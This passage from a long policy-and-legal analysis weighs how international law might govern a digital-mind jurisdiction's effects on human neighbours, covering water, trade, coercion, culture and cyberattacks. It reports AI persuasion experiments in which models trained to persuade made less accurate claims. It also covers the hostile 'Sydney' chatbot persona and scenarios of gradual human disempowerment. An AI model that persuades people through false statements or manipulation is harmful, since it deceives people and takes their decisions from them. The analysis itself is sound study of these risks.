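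The objection to a human minimum is that it favours one kind of mind. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether privileging humans over digital minds of equal moral status would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. Elsewhere they partly answer this worry by pointing out that beings of equal status can have different interests and so deserve different treatment. A person without water dies within days, while operators could save a digital mind and restart it when water was available again. A minimum based on the risk of permanent loss is therefore easier to defend than one based on species, and it would also protect the cooling for any minds that could not survive being paused.

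The most workable treaty would probably protect this minimum on both sides and divide the rest into fixed shares, with regular reviews. It would be easy to honour at 10 gigawatts, since household water and cooling together would take less than 13 of the 200 cubic metres in the dry season. Growth would strain it, because if the jurisdiction became a hundred times as large, its cooling towers would need twice the river's dry-season flow.

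### Resources that nobody owns yet

Growth on that scale would lead digital minds to seek resources beyond any shared river. Bostrom and Shulman expect the overwhelming majority of future resources to lie in outer space, where a society with early access could grow far larger than the others. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids states to claim territory there but has no formula for sharing what they extract. Bostrom and Shulman want to supplement the treaty, and suggest that one could plausibly argue for leaving existing humanity in control of a significant fraction of all accessible resources, for example 10 percent.

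Equitable use offers a method for negotiating such shares, but its rules were written for watercourses that cross borders. If digital minds mined an asteroid that no human had ever used, humans would lose only the chance to use it later, which Article 6 would count as a "potential use" if the asteroid were a river. The Kishenganga case shows how much an early start can help, so humans would have the best chance of securing a share by treaty before the digital side had built anything there.

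## Economic pressure

A digital jurisdiction could make people in human territory poorer even if it paid the market price for all its electricity, because its demand could raise their electricity bills and its workers could undercut their wages. The law of transboundary harm has mostly not covered such losses, even in the Trail Smelter dispute, where the losses resulted from smelter fumes.

### Lost trade in Northport

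The town of Northport, Washington, shrank from 906 people in 1920 to 391 in 1930. Its traders and professionals wanted compensation for the customers they had lost. In 1931 the International Joint Commission recommended nothing for them, calling the claims "too remote and indefinite". It rejected Stevens County's claim for lost taxes on the same ground but found that the county deserved compensation for damage to its own property.

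The United States again sought damages before the arbitral tribunal, arguing that businesses had lost trade and goodwill because the fumes had impoverished local residents. In the United Nations text of the 1938 decision, the tribunal calls such damage "too indirect, remote and uncertain to be appraised". It added that none of the American cases cited by counsel had awarded a business damages for a nuisance that left its customers unable to buy. The United States had also failed to prove that the fumes caused the losses. Proving this would have been difficult, since the closure of a smaller American smelter in 1921 could also have driven customers away.

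A farmer could recover for a damaged crop, but a shop where the farmer used to spend money could not recover for its lost sales. Workers who lost their jobs to digital competitors would have a weaker claim than the shop, because their loss would not meet the International Law Commission's physical consequences test. Some oil-spill funds pay for certain economic losses, but only after oil has polluted something.

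### Why a price rise need not waste anything

Economists also treat these losses differently because they are price effects, meaning losses or gains that reach other people only through changed prices or wages. Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, explain the traditional view that price effects do not make an economy less efficient, because sellers gain what buyers lose.

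Suppose demand from the digital jurisdiction raises the price of electricity in human territory from $50 to $150 a megawatt-hour. A household that uses 4 megawatt-hours a year pays $400 more, and its suppliers receive $400 more for the same electricity. If instead warm water from the jurisdiction killed $400 worth of fish, the fishery would lose $400 and nobody would gain it.

The household might respond by cutting its use to 3.6 megawatt-hours. If the electricity it gave up had been worth an average of $100 a megawatt-hour to it, it would lose $40 worth of heating or lighting. A digital buyer would pay $60 for that electricity, so it is worth at least that much to the buyer. The household is worse off, but the electricity has gone to someone who values it more, at least in money.

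A general right to compensation for price effects would be a bad idea. A new factory raises the price of something its neighbours buy, and a cheaper product takes customers from its competitors. If everyone who lost out could sue, those who gained would have to pay compensation for changes that made the two societies richer overall.

### Where that reasoning fails

One assumption Greenwald and Stiglitz use to make the gains and losses cancel is that all profits go to people within the economy. This assumption can fail when profits cross a border. If the 5 million people downstream in the river example live in 2 million households, their bills rise by $800 million a year. If digital minds own the power stations, that money leaves human territory. The gains and losses still cancel across the two jurisdictions combined, but a human government responsible only for its own people counts a loss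 of $800 million a year.

Where the power stations are located may matter even more than who owns them, because a government can tax stations on its own land. If the stations were in human territory and also supplied the digital jurisdiction, the 88 terawatt-hours sold to that jurisdiction would bring in about $13 billion a year at the new price. A 6 percent tax on this revenue would be enough to reimburse every household. The human government could not collect this tax if the stations were across the border.

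Missing insurance is another problem. Lee and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*, point out that people cannot insure their earning ability. Their model has two groups of producers, each making a different good. Each producer decides how much to make in each of two equally likely futures before knowing which will occur, and everyone trades afterwards. In one numerical example, everyone's expected well-being would rise from 1.2091 to 1.2106 if they all took bigger risks than they would choose individually. In another, everyone would gain if they all took smaller risks.

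Greenwald and Stiglitz generalise the point. When markets are incomplete or people lack information, which they consider true of practically all economies, price changes can cause real inefficiency, and some tax or subsidy could almost always make everyone better off. This weakens the claim that digital competition must be efficient because it works through prices. But there could be too little competition as well as too much, as Lee and Zeckhauser's two examples illustrate. The 1986 model also has a single government that can tax some people and compensate others, whereas two jurisdictions would need a treaty to do this.

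The most serious problem is that wages could fall below what a person needs to live. At $150 a megawatt-hour, a digital worker that ran on 100 watts would use about $131 of electricity a year. Hardware would add to the cost, but if competition drove pay down towards the total, no human could survive on it. In theory the winners would gain enough to compensate the losers and still be better off, but the theory doesn't ensure that they would do so, and many of them would live beyond the reach of the losers' tax authorities. Humans who owned land or shares might do very well, but that would not help those who had only their labour to sell.

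### What the China shock did to workers

The best evidence on the damage lawful competition can do comes from the "China shock", the surge in Chinese manufactured exports that followed the country's market reforms. China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 3.1 percent in 1991 to 17.6 percent in 2015. Economists had expected the losses in rich countries to be mild and widely spread, because workers could move to other industries or towns.

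Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, compared American commuting zones (groups of counties that form a local labour market) that had specialised in industries China entered, such as furniture, with zones that had not. The economists used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries to separate China's growing capacity from changes in American demand.

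"On the Persistence of the China Shock" estimates that Chinese competition reduced the share of working-age people in the US with manufacturing jobs by 1.54 percentage points between 2000 and 2019, which was 55 percent of the total decline. For every 100 manufacturing jobs lost to this competition, total employment fell by about 86, because few of the displaced workers found other work. The competition stopped intensifying around 2010, but it was still affecting jobs and incomes in 2019. Extra government benefits replaced very little of the lost income.

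Cheaper goods made up some of it, but economists disagree about how much. The number of zones that ended up poorer depends on the answer:

| Assumed average gain from trade with China | Zones with a net loss | Share of US population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 percent | 223 | 32.8 percent |
| 0.44 percent | 173 | 15.9 percent |
| 1.25 percent | 82 | 6.3 percent |

The income estimate behind these figures is only marginally statistically significant over the full period, so the exact counts are uncertain. The method is also better suited to comparing how places fared than to measuring what happened to the whole country. Even so, consumer gains would have to be enormous to leave no zone poorer.

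*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), a later study with worker-level records, found that after 2010 the exposed places more than replaced the jobs they had lost, mostly with lower-paid work in services. The exposed workers did not recover as well. Young people and immigrants took many of the new jobs, while former factory workers became less likely to move elsewhere for work. Because fewer people left, the share of residents with a job fell even as the number of jobs grew. A government that measured harm by counting jobs in its territory could therefore conclude that the damage was over while the original victims were still worse off.

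Evidence on AI is more recent and less settled. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found practically no effect on earnings or hours. Both could be right if employers keep their existing staff but hire fewer beginners. Most of the decline in manufacturing jobs during the China shock similarly came from young people who went into other work. Neither study provides much evidence about the stronger AI systems that came later.

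A digital workforce could have larger effects than China did. China's rapid growth slowed once much of its rural workforce had moved to the cities, but software can copy itself as long as there is hardware to run it. Americans who lost factory jobs could look for work in shops, schools and hospitals, but digital minds might compete for some of those jobs too.

### Could competition be a harm?

A loss is not always a harm in the sense that creates a duty. A runner who comes second loses the prize, but the winner has not harmed her. The case for treating digital competition differently has five steps:

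1. Competition from digital minds could push many people's earnings below the cost of living.
2. Those people could not insure against this or escape it by moving or retraining.
3. Losing the means to live damages health and shortens lives, and the law already protects people from such damage when its cause is smoke.
4. The digital jurisdiction could foresee the danger and reduce it at little cost to itself.
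5. A society harms its neighbours if it foreseeably does them this kind of damage when it could cheaply avoid it.

The claim about earnings is uncertain because digital labour would also make many things cheaper. A person whose income halved might live as well as before if prices halved too. But some prices could rise, as electricity does in the example, and land and food could also become more expensive if digital minds wanted the same sites and power. The China shock made some places poorer without generally leaving people destitute, so it only partly supports the claim.

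Escape seems difficult. Displaced American workers mostly stayed where they were, and private insurance for earning ability still does not exist. A human government could compensate for this by taxing those who gain and supporting those who lose. The digital side could then argue that any destitution was the human government's fault. This is a good objection as long as enough of the gains remain in human territory for that government to tax.

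A further objection is that human employers choose to hire digital workers and human customers choose the cheaper product, so no one's job is taken by force. The same could be said of any successful exporter, and few people think China owes compensation to North Carolina's furniture makers. Limiting the argument to losses that threaten survival avoids most of this difficulty. A person who sets events in motion can also remain responsible for the harm when other people's choices were foreseeable, though those choices weaken the causal link.

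The burden of reducing the danger depends on the method. Slowing digital growth could place a heavy burden on the digital minds that would otherwise exist or find work, and it would deprive human consumers of cheaper goods. Sharing part of the gains could be a light burden if digital minds became as rich as their advocates expect. The argument is therefore most convincing as a case for a duty to share the gains with people whose livelihoods digital competition has destroyed. It does not justify a general duty to stop competing, and no international court has recognised either duty.

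### Safeguards and anti-subsidy duties

Trade law takes account of lost sales and jobs. Under the safeguards agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO), a government may temporarily restrict imports of a product if a surge in those imports causes or threatens "serious injury" to the domestic industry that makes similar or competing goods. This means a significant overall impairment of the industry's position. Investigators consider sales, market share, profits and employment, among other things, and must not blame imports for damage that something else caused.

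If the digital jurisdiction opened robot factories and flooded human territory with cheap furniture, the human government could investigate and then impose a safeguard, which is a temporary tariff or quota. The safeguard could last up to four years, or eight with an extension, and the government would not have to show that the digital side had done anything wrong. But safeguards normally apply to imports from every country, so human exporters would suffer too. The government would also have to offer trade concessions to the affected exporters, who could eventually retaliate if it did not. The injured side may therefore have to compensate the side that caused the injury, whereas in a harm case compensation usually goes the other way.

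A bigger limitation is that the agreement covers only goods. Digital minds would probably sell mostly services, such as accounting, design and legal advice. In the WTO's 1994 services treaty, governments promised to negotiate emergency safeguards, but they never agreed on any. A human government could still restrict services in sectors it had not committed to open.

To impose anti-subsidy (countervailing) duties, an importing country must prove that a government has given a financial benefit to particular companies or industries. It must also show that the subsidised goods are causing "material injury", a lower threshold than serious injury, and must again separate out harm from other causes. The duty cannot exceed the subsidy. If the digital government gave its furniture factories free electricity worth $20 a chair, the human government could charge a duty of up to $20 on each chair. These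 rules would not let it offset a further $60 advantage from cheap digital labour, because low wages are not a subsidy.

All of this assumes that the digital jurisdiction belongs to the WTO. It would not have to be a state to join, since the WTO also admits separate customs territories that control their own trade, such as Hong Kong. If it had neither WTO membership nor another trade treaty, human governments could raise tariffs against it whenever they liked, so membership would protect digital exporters more than human workers.

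Tariffs might not help those workers much. Autor and colleagues (2021) report that the American tariffs on China under the first Trump administration raised prices without increasing employment in the protected industries. They know of no research that would justify using trade barriers to help workers already hurt by imports. A safeguard introduced early might do better than one introduced after the factories had closed, but it would still expire after eight years at most, whereas support for displaced workers could continue for as long as they needed it.

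### When economic pressure becomes coercion

A price rise caused by ordinary demand differs from one that a government engineers to coerce a neighbour. The leading case on this difference is *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The International Court of Justice held that a state may not use "methods of coercion" to influence matters that another state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political and economic system or its foreign policy. The Court found that the United States had broken this rule against intervention by arming and training rebels in Nicaragua.

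Nicaragua also complained that the United States had put economic pressure on it by stopping aid, cutting its sugar quota by 90 percent and finally imposing a complete trade embargo. The Court did not consider these measures a breach of the rule against intervention. The embargo was unlawful only because it violated a friendship treaty between the two countries. Without such a commitment, a state does not have to keep trading with another state.

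The judgment would therefore offer human governments little protection if a digital jurisdiction threatened to stop selling them services unless they changed their laws. The governments could argue that the Court had ruled only on the measures before it, and that cutting off the systems that ran a country's hospitals and power grid would be far more coercive than reducing a sugar quota. If a court agreed, they could demand an end to the pressure and compensation for the damage, and could respond with proportionate countermeasures. A simpler option under the judgment, if no treaty prevented it, would be to close their own markets to digital labour, which would not break the rule against intervention.

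The European Union's anti-coercion regulation, in force since December 2023, applies when a foreign country uses or threatens measures affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a policy. The European Commission investigates, and the member states decide by qualified majority whether coercion has occurred. The EU must first try to end the pressure through talks. If these fail, it can impose tariffs, restrict services and investment, or exclude companies from public contracts. It can also ask the other country to repair the damage.

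Under the regulation, purpose matters more than the size of the loss. The EU could not act under it if ordinary digital purchases raised a household's electricity bill by $400, but the same increase could be part of a coercive measure if a digital government deliberately bought up electricity until a European parliament repealed a limit on AI copying. The EU would need evidence that the purchases were meant to force the repeal, and a careful government might never put that demand in writing. Human countries outside the EU would need similar laws.

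Retaliation would also be risky for a country that depended on a digital jurisdiction for essential services. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* defines AI coercion as using or withholding AI systems, networks or hardware to influence another nation. It warns that a few companies and countries already control the supply of these, and that dependence gives them leverage before anyone makes a threat. It recommends agreements among trusted countries to guarantee access, modelled partly on the emergency oil reserves that industrial nations created after the 1973 crisis. A human jurisdiction might similarly keep spare computing capacity on its own territory and AI systems without interests of their own, enough to run hospitals, water and power during a dispute.

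## Cultural influence

A digital jurisdiction could also change human societies without threatening anyone, by making songs, films, arguments and companions that people across the border prefer to what they had before. Because these people choose to watch and listen, it is harder to say what wrong they have suffered than it was for the residents of Washington state, who did not choose to breathe the smelter's fumes. Cultural influence also fails the physical consequences test in the Commission's articles, so any legal limit on it has to come from elsewhere.

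*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) counts long-term cultural and informational effects among the gradual harms that AI could do across borders. Whether a particular change is a harm depends largely on how real the audience's choice was. The case for calling it one is strongest for deception, or covert interference. Someone who follows a political commentator without knowing that a foreign government runs the account has not chosen to listen to that government. The case is weaker for open persuasion, where listeners know who is speaking but may be badly outmatched, as a voter would be in an argument with a digital mind that had rehearsed it against a million simulated voters. It is weakest for ordinary attraction, where people like what they get, as audiences worldwide like American films.

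### Lies and covert interference

Governments tried to ban harmful broadcasts across borders in the early years of radio. A League of Nations treaty, the *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* (1936), requires each party to stop broadcasts from its territory that damage international understanding by inciting people to act against another party's internal order or security. Each party must also prevent broadcasts that incite war against another party, and stop those likely to harm international understanding through statements that the broadcaster knows, or ought to know, are incorrect. If the error is discovered only later, the party must have it corrected. These duties extend to private stations, and a party can take a dispute to arbitration or a court.

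The treaty therefore forbids certain lies and incitement, but not honest advocacy or entertainment. Its main weakness was its membership. Italy and Hungary withheld their signatures and the Soviet Union signed with reservations, according to the Poverty Bay Herald's *Influence of Radio* (1936). Germany, Japan and the United States did not sign either, so the treaty did not bind several of the governments whose propaganda its members had most reason to fear. The treaty outlived the League, and a later UN General Assembly resolution, *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace*, describes it as still in force and as an important part of freedom of information.

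A similar treaty with a digital jurisdiction would need to cover more than broadcasting. A neighbouring government can record and check a radio broadcast because everyone receives the same message, but a digital companion could privately tell each of the 5 million people downstream something slightly different. That probably wouldn't count as broadcasting under the 1936 treaty, and the only evidence of a lie might be in one person's chat history. Inspectors could find it by reading private conversations, but many people would object to that more than to the lie.

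The rule against intervention also fits poorly, because it requires coercion. Suppose a digital government secretly ran a million fake citizens during a human election. It could argue that it had coerced nobody. The human government could reply that the deception took a decision away from the voters entitled to make it. The reply seems stronger, but *Nicaragua v. United States* concerned armed rebels and trade measures and does not settle the point. A specific ban on such deception would be safer. Bostrom and Shulman suggest norms or laws against AI deceit in various domains, and a human legislature could start by requiring foreign digital speakers to identify themselves.

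### When the speaker is open but far more capable

Satellites raised the problem of open persuasion in the 1970s, when they made it possible to broadcast television straight into homes in another country without a local station. After about ten years of negotiation, the UN General Assembly adopted the *Principles Governing the Use by States of Artificial Earth Satellites* (1982). Under these principles, a state that plans such a service should notify the countries meant to receive it and consult any that ask. Only then should the service begin, based on "agreements and/or arrangements" that follow the rules of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies. If a signal meant for the broadcaster's own population unavoidably spills over the border, only the Union's rules apply.

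The vote was 107 to 13, with 13 abstentions. The UN General Assembly's *100th Plenary Meeting* (1982) lists the opponents as Belgium, Denmark, West Germany, Iceland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some of the states that did not oppose the text disagreed about what it meant. Mexico voted for it on the understanding that a broadcaster needed the receiving state's prior agreement, while Chile regretted that the text did not clearly require prior consent. France abstained, and denied that the principles could make a state responsible for the content of programmes. Turkey voted in favour but insisted that the principles must be consistent with the free flow of information.

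The resolution is not binding, and many of the countries best able to run such services opposed it. It is therefore poor evidence of a customary rule that a digital jurisdiction must ask before addressing people in human territory. It is more useful as a model for a treaty, but negotiators would have to choose between its provisions on notice and consultation, which would let a human government prepare its schools, regulators and broadcasters, and its requirement of agreement, which would let that government decide what its citizens may hear.

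Ecuador made the best argument for prior consultation. Its delegate said that freedom of information must include the possibility of choosing, and that a captive audience saturated by satellite programmes could only choose to turn off the television. This argument is weak when a digital service competes with thousands of others, but it would be much stronger if digital minds came to supply most of the news, teaching and conversation in a human country.

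#### Evidence on AI persuasion

Experiments already show that AI can change minds in conversation. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 people were assigned to short debates against either another person or GPT-4, a model that is now several generations old. Some opponents also received basic facts about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than human opponents in 64.4 percent of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive.

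*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger experiments, with 19 models, 707 political issues and nearly 77,000 participants. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 percent, and better instructions increased it by up to 27 percent. Both mattered more than tailoring the message to the individual or using a larger model. These methods also made the models' claims less accurate.

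People in an experiment have agreed to pay attention, so these effects would probably be smaller in ordinary life, where they can end the conversation. But a digital companion might talk to the same person every day for years, and the models in these studies were far weaker than a digital society's best speakers would be. If the loss of accuracy means that the most persuasive systems persuade people partly by saying false things, a rule against false statements would limit some of their power without requiring regulators to decide how persuasive is too persuasive.

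#### Should freedom of speech change?

Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose that freedom of speech needs adapting for AIs with superhuman abilities, much as campaign finance laws may limit the speech of billionaires and corporations. They suggest that people might deal with extremely persuasive systems only through special interfaces or "guardian AIs", which would help them evaluate the arguments. Society might also restrict the use of extreme persuasion until it had developed better defences. They worry that important values may be fragile when AI shapes culture and propaganda, and that a person persuaded to adopt new motives may not want to change back.

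The campaign finance comparison supports some limits better than others. A spending cap applies to every candidate, whether or not their advertisements are right. An equivalent rule could cap the number of accounts a digital government runs, or the hours its agents spend canvassing voters, regardless of what they say. A rule against "excessive persuasiveness" would be more dangerous, because speakers can also persuade by knowing more and being correct. For example, a government caught covering up an epidemic would have a motive to call the digital analysts who exposed it manipulative.

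The case for free information rests mainly on the rights and interests of the audience. Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects the right to seek and receive information "regardless of frontiers", so a ban on digital speech would restrict human listeners whether or not digital minds had rights of their own. Those listeners might lose a great deal, since Bostrom and Shulman expect advanced AI to help people discern more truths and make better forecasts. For people living under a dictatorship, a newspaper from a digital jurisdiction might be the only honest one they could read.

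A guardian AI could avoid some of these losses if the listener chose it and could switch it off. A compulsory guardian chosen by the state would be a censor in every conversation. Human governments would do better to rely on disclosure, rules against deceit and limits on volume, and to reserve outright restrictions for techniques that demonstrably bypass judgment. An independent court should decide when such restrictions apply, because governments have too much to gain from calling criticism manipulation.

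### Culture that no longer needs human hosts

Attraction involves neither lies nor pressure, so calling it harmful requires a different argument. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) offers one based on cultural evolution. It treats beliefs, practices and works of art as variants that compete to spread. Until now, every variant has needed human hosts. Useful ones, such as recipes and ways of settling quarrels, often spread because they helped the communities that adopted them. Harmful ones could also spread, but a culture that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. This dependence on human hosts roughly limited how bad a culture could become for people.

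AI could remove that limit by creating, spreading and consuming culture. Cultural variants might then succeed because they are easy for machines to understand and pass on. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the character entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. The damage was small, but the character could survive without any human community adopting its outlook.

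Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, human culture flourishes but becomes marginal. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more expressive than ever but have little influence within modern states. They do not consider this outcome obviously bad in itself, but say it would leave people less able to steer their culture away from harmful trends. In absolute disempowerment, culture changes too fast for humans to follow, or humans become a resource in cultural battles they cannot understand.

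Separate jurisdictions could make the problem worse or better. An idea that was disastrous for humans could thrive in a digital jurisdiction, where it would not harm its hosts, and keep spreading from there however many human communities it ruined. But separation would also leave human schools, courts and elections under human control, which would preserve some of the dependence on people that Kulveit and colleagues fear losing. The argument is a forecast, and it could fail if AI progress stalls. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios like this one for assuming uninterrupted technological progress.

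Some early evidence suggests that machines are changing how people express themselves. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 740,000 hours of academic talks and podcasts. Words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common after its release. Some speakers may have been reading from scripts that ChatGPT helped to write, but the pattern also appeared in conversational podcasts.

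*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) reports a study in which 118 people in India and the United States wrote about topics from their own cultures, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. The sample is small, but the study comes closest to the spillover at issue here, because a tool built largely in one culture changed how people in another wrote about their own, without anyone needing to intend it. It does not show that anyone is worse off. Borrowing a few words is no more harmful than the use of French words in English. A loss of variety would matter most if it left a society with fewer ideas to draw on when circumstances changed.

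### What governments may protect

UNESCO's *Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions* (2005) is the main treaty on cultural loss. It lets governments support domestic culture through regulation, public funding, public broadcasting and measures that give domestic works a place among those available. A government may also take "all appropriate measures" consistent with the treaty if cultural expressions on its territory face extinction or another serious threat. No party may use the treaty to infringe human rights, including freedom of expression and people's ability to choose what they watch and read.

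The treaty protects a government's freedom to act at home but does not make it wrongful to export popular culture, so a country overwhelmed by digital entertainment could not use it to demand compensation. Enforcement is also weak, because disputes go to negotiation, mediation or conciliation, and a government can opt out of conciliation when it joins. A digital jurisdiction might also invoke the treaty, because the text defines cultural expressions as those that result from "the creativity of individuals, groups and societies" and does not require the individuals to be human.

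The Convention also leaves its parties' obligations under other treaties unchanged, and WTO rules limit what they can do. In the 1990s Canada tried to protect its magazines from "split-run" editions, which largely reused the articles of a foreign magazine but sold their advertising space to companies seeking Canadian readers. Foreign magazines already made up 81.4 percent of English-language newsstand circulation. Canada feared a downward spiral in which a magazine that lost advertising would spend less on articles, lose readers, and then lose more advertising. The United States complained, and Canada lost on every measure, as set out in the WTO Appellate Body's *Canada* (1997):

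| Canadian measure | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on importing split-runs | Unlawful | WTO rules generally forbid import bans |
| Tax of 80 percent on the value of a split-run's advertising | Unlawful | Competing Canadian magazines did not pay it |
| Cheaper commercial postage for Canadian magazines | Unlawful | It treated imported magazines worse |
| Government-funded postage rates for Canadian magazines | Unlawful | Only actual payments to domestic producers qualify for the subsidy exception |

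The WTO Appellate Body found that American and Canadian newsmagazines such as *Time* and *Maclean's* competed directly, rejecting Canada's argument that magazines written for Canadians were a different product. A human government would probably also fail if it argued that a novel by a person and a similar novel by a digital mind were different products, at least if both were sold as printed books. Under the ruling, a government may still pay subsidies to domestic producers, even from the proceeds of a tax, as long as the tax itself treats imports fairly.

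The second dispute concerned books, films, recordings and videos in China. According to the Japanese research institute RIETI, China let only state-owned companies import them, barred or disadvantaged foreign-invested distributors, and limited imported works to narrower distribution channels than domestic ones. China argued that the import restrictions were necessary to protect public morals, but it lost the appeal in the WTO Appellate Body's *China* (2009). IP-Watch's *WTO Adopts Appellate Body Report on US-China Film Distribution Dispute* (2010) reported that observers then expected China to let foreign distributors import without going through state-owned channels.

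Under the ruling, Chinese officials could still screen and censor foreign works, but China could not use screening to justify reserving the import business for state companies. Trade law therefore gives little protection against censorship, and a digital jurisdiction that won a similar case might gain the right to ship films that a censor would then reject.

Digital entertainment would mostly be a service, which human governments can restrict unless they have promised to open that sector. They should check whether their old promises cover digital products. The Taiwanese law newsletter 經貿法訊 (2010) explains that one issue in the China appeal was a ban on foreign-invested companies distributing recordings electronically. China argued that it had agreed to open only the market in physical recordings, but it lost on this issue too.

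### Testing three responses on free entertainment

Suppose the digital jurisdiction in the river example starts offering free films, music and games to the 5 million people downstream. The works contain no hidden messages or false claims, and people like them. Each person used to spend $400 a year on human-made entertainment, or $2 billion in total. Within a few years, these works take up 80 percent of viewing time, and spending on human-made work falls by the same proportion, to $400 million a year.

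On these facts, no rule of international law requires the digital jurisdiction to stop or pay. Most people have gained free entertainment they prefer, and the artists' lost income is a price effect. But some losses fall on people who never chose the new service. Viewers who still prefer local drama may lose it because the studio has closed, and a small language could lose most of its new films because its younger speakers watch something else.

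**Labelling** would tell viewers which works humans had made. It costs little and leaves everyone free to choose. If labels led people to move a tenth of their digital viewing hours back to human works, the human share of viewing would rise from 20 to 28 percent. The effect could easily be smaller, because people in this example already know who made the entertainment and enjoy it anyway. Labels would also become less meaningful as human writers used digital editors and actors. They are worth having mainly to prevent deception, such as a digital singer posing as a human one.

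**Quotas** would reserve space for human-made work. They suit cinemas and television channels, which have limited hours to fill, and WTO rules explicitly allow governments to reserve cinema screen time for domestic films. An online catalogue has no fixed number of hours to fill. If a service offered 10 million digital titles and human artists had made only 30,000, requiring 30 percent of the catalogue to be human-made would cap it at 100,000 titles. The service would have to remove more than 99 percent of its digital works, and viewers could still spend all their time on the remaining 70,000. To change what people watch at home, a quota would have to limit their access to digital works, which conflicts with the freedom to choose that the UNESCO treaty protects.

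A subsidy would keep human work available without taking anything away. Replacing all the lost income would cost $1.6 billion a year, or $320 per resident, less than each person used to spend on entertainment. A government could raise part of the money by taxing advertising on all entertainment services at the same rate, whoever made the programmes. If the digital service carried no advertising and charged nothing, it would have no revenue to tax, and the money would have to come from general taxation.

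A generous subsidy could keep studios open without attracting viewers. This might produce the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, with more human films than ever but few people watching them. It could also make artists dependent on officials who dislike criticism. Giving each resident $320 in vouchers to spend on any human-made work would reduce that danger and keep artists answerable to an audience. This seems the best use of public money among the three responses, with labels to make the vouchers workable and quotas only where screen time is limited. Vouchers would also help small-language communities keep making films for themselves, though no lawful measure would change their children's preferences if they still preferred digital films.

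## Harm from human territory to a digital society

A digital jurisdiction could also suffer harm from across a border. If it were a state, or were located in one, its human neighbours would owe it the same care they expect from it. The human country where the harm began would then be the state of origin.

Cooling water is the simplest case because existing law already covers it. Suppose another human country lies upstream of the digital jurisdiction in the river example. The cooling towers need only about 4 cubic metres of water a second, so upstream farmers would have to take nearly the whole river before the towers ran short. Heat released upstream would cause problems much sooner. When the dry-season river arrives at 27°C and the limit is 28°C, the jurisdiction can release only 0.8 gigawatts of heat into it. An upstream power station releasing the same amount would use up the whole allowance.

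Power cuts are a harder case, whichever side causes them. The duty of prevention would cover a fault that spread from a human grid, but perhaps not a decision to disconnect the digital society's computers to keep hospitals running.

### Malware and the duty to control one's territory

Several governments raised the risk of attacks on data centers at a UN meeting in July 2026, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR). The stakes would be higher if digital populations lived in the data centers. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a breach could risk "mass murder or alteration". They add that massacring humans destroys a country's production, whereas attackers could replace a digital population, leave the hardware intact and take the production for themselves.

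If criminals launched such an attack from human territory, two duties might require the government there to act. The first comes from the *Corfu Channel* case, which held that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026) explains that this duty applies only if the state knows of the danger and has a real possibility of preventing or reducing the harm. The second is the no-harm rule, which also covers lawful activities. Costa Rica is unusually explicit that both duties apply online. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Due diligence* reproduces its statement along with those of many other governments.

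The International Law Commission's example of stored weapons suggests that the no-harm rule would cover malware released by accident. A self-spreading program that escaped from a research laboratory and crossed the border would resemble an accidental explosion of the weapons. A deliberate attack would resemble firing them, so the *Corfu Channel* duty would fit it better.

The best-known attempt to work out the details is the Tallinn Manual. After a major cyber incident in Estonia in 2007, a cyber defence centre in Tallinn asked a group of experts for their views on how international law applies to cyber activities. *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2018), an article about the manual's second edition, explains that the first edition covered armed conflict and the second also covers peacetime. The manual is not law. Its Rule 6 sets out the general duty of due diligence, and Rule 7 requires a state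 to take all feasible measures to end cyber operations from its territory that affect another state's rights and have serious adverse consequences there. The experts agreed unanimously that this duty already exists, but they did not think it required states to prevent attacks in advance.

Governments are more divided. France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the African Union, among others, accept a binding duty. Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States do not think one has been established, and Canada is still studying the question. Most governments have not taken a public position on how international law applies in cyberspace. *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026) counts only 37 that have.

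Israel argues that a government can usually oversee a polluting power plant, whereas cyberspace is mostly private and decentralized. This is a reasonable excuse for a human government whose citizens own millions of computers, but it would be a poor one for a digital government that ran every machine in its territory.

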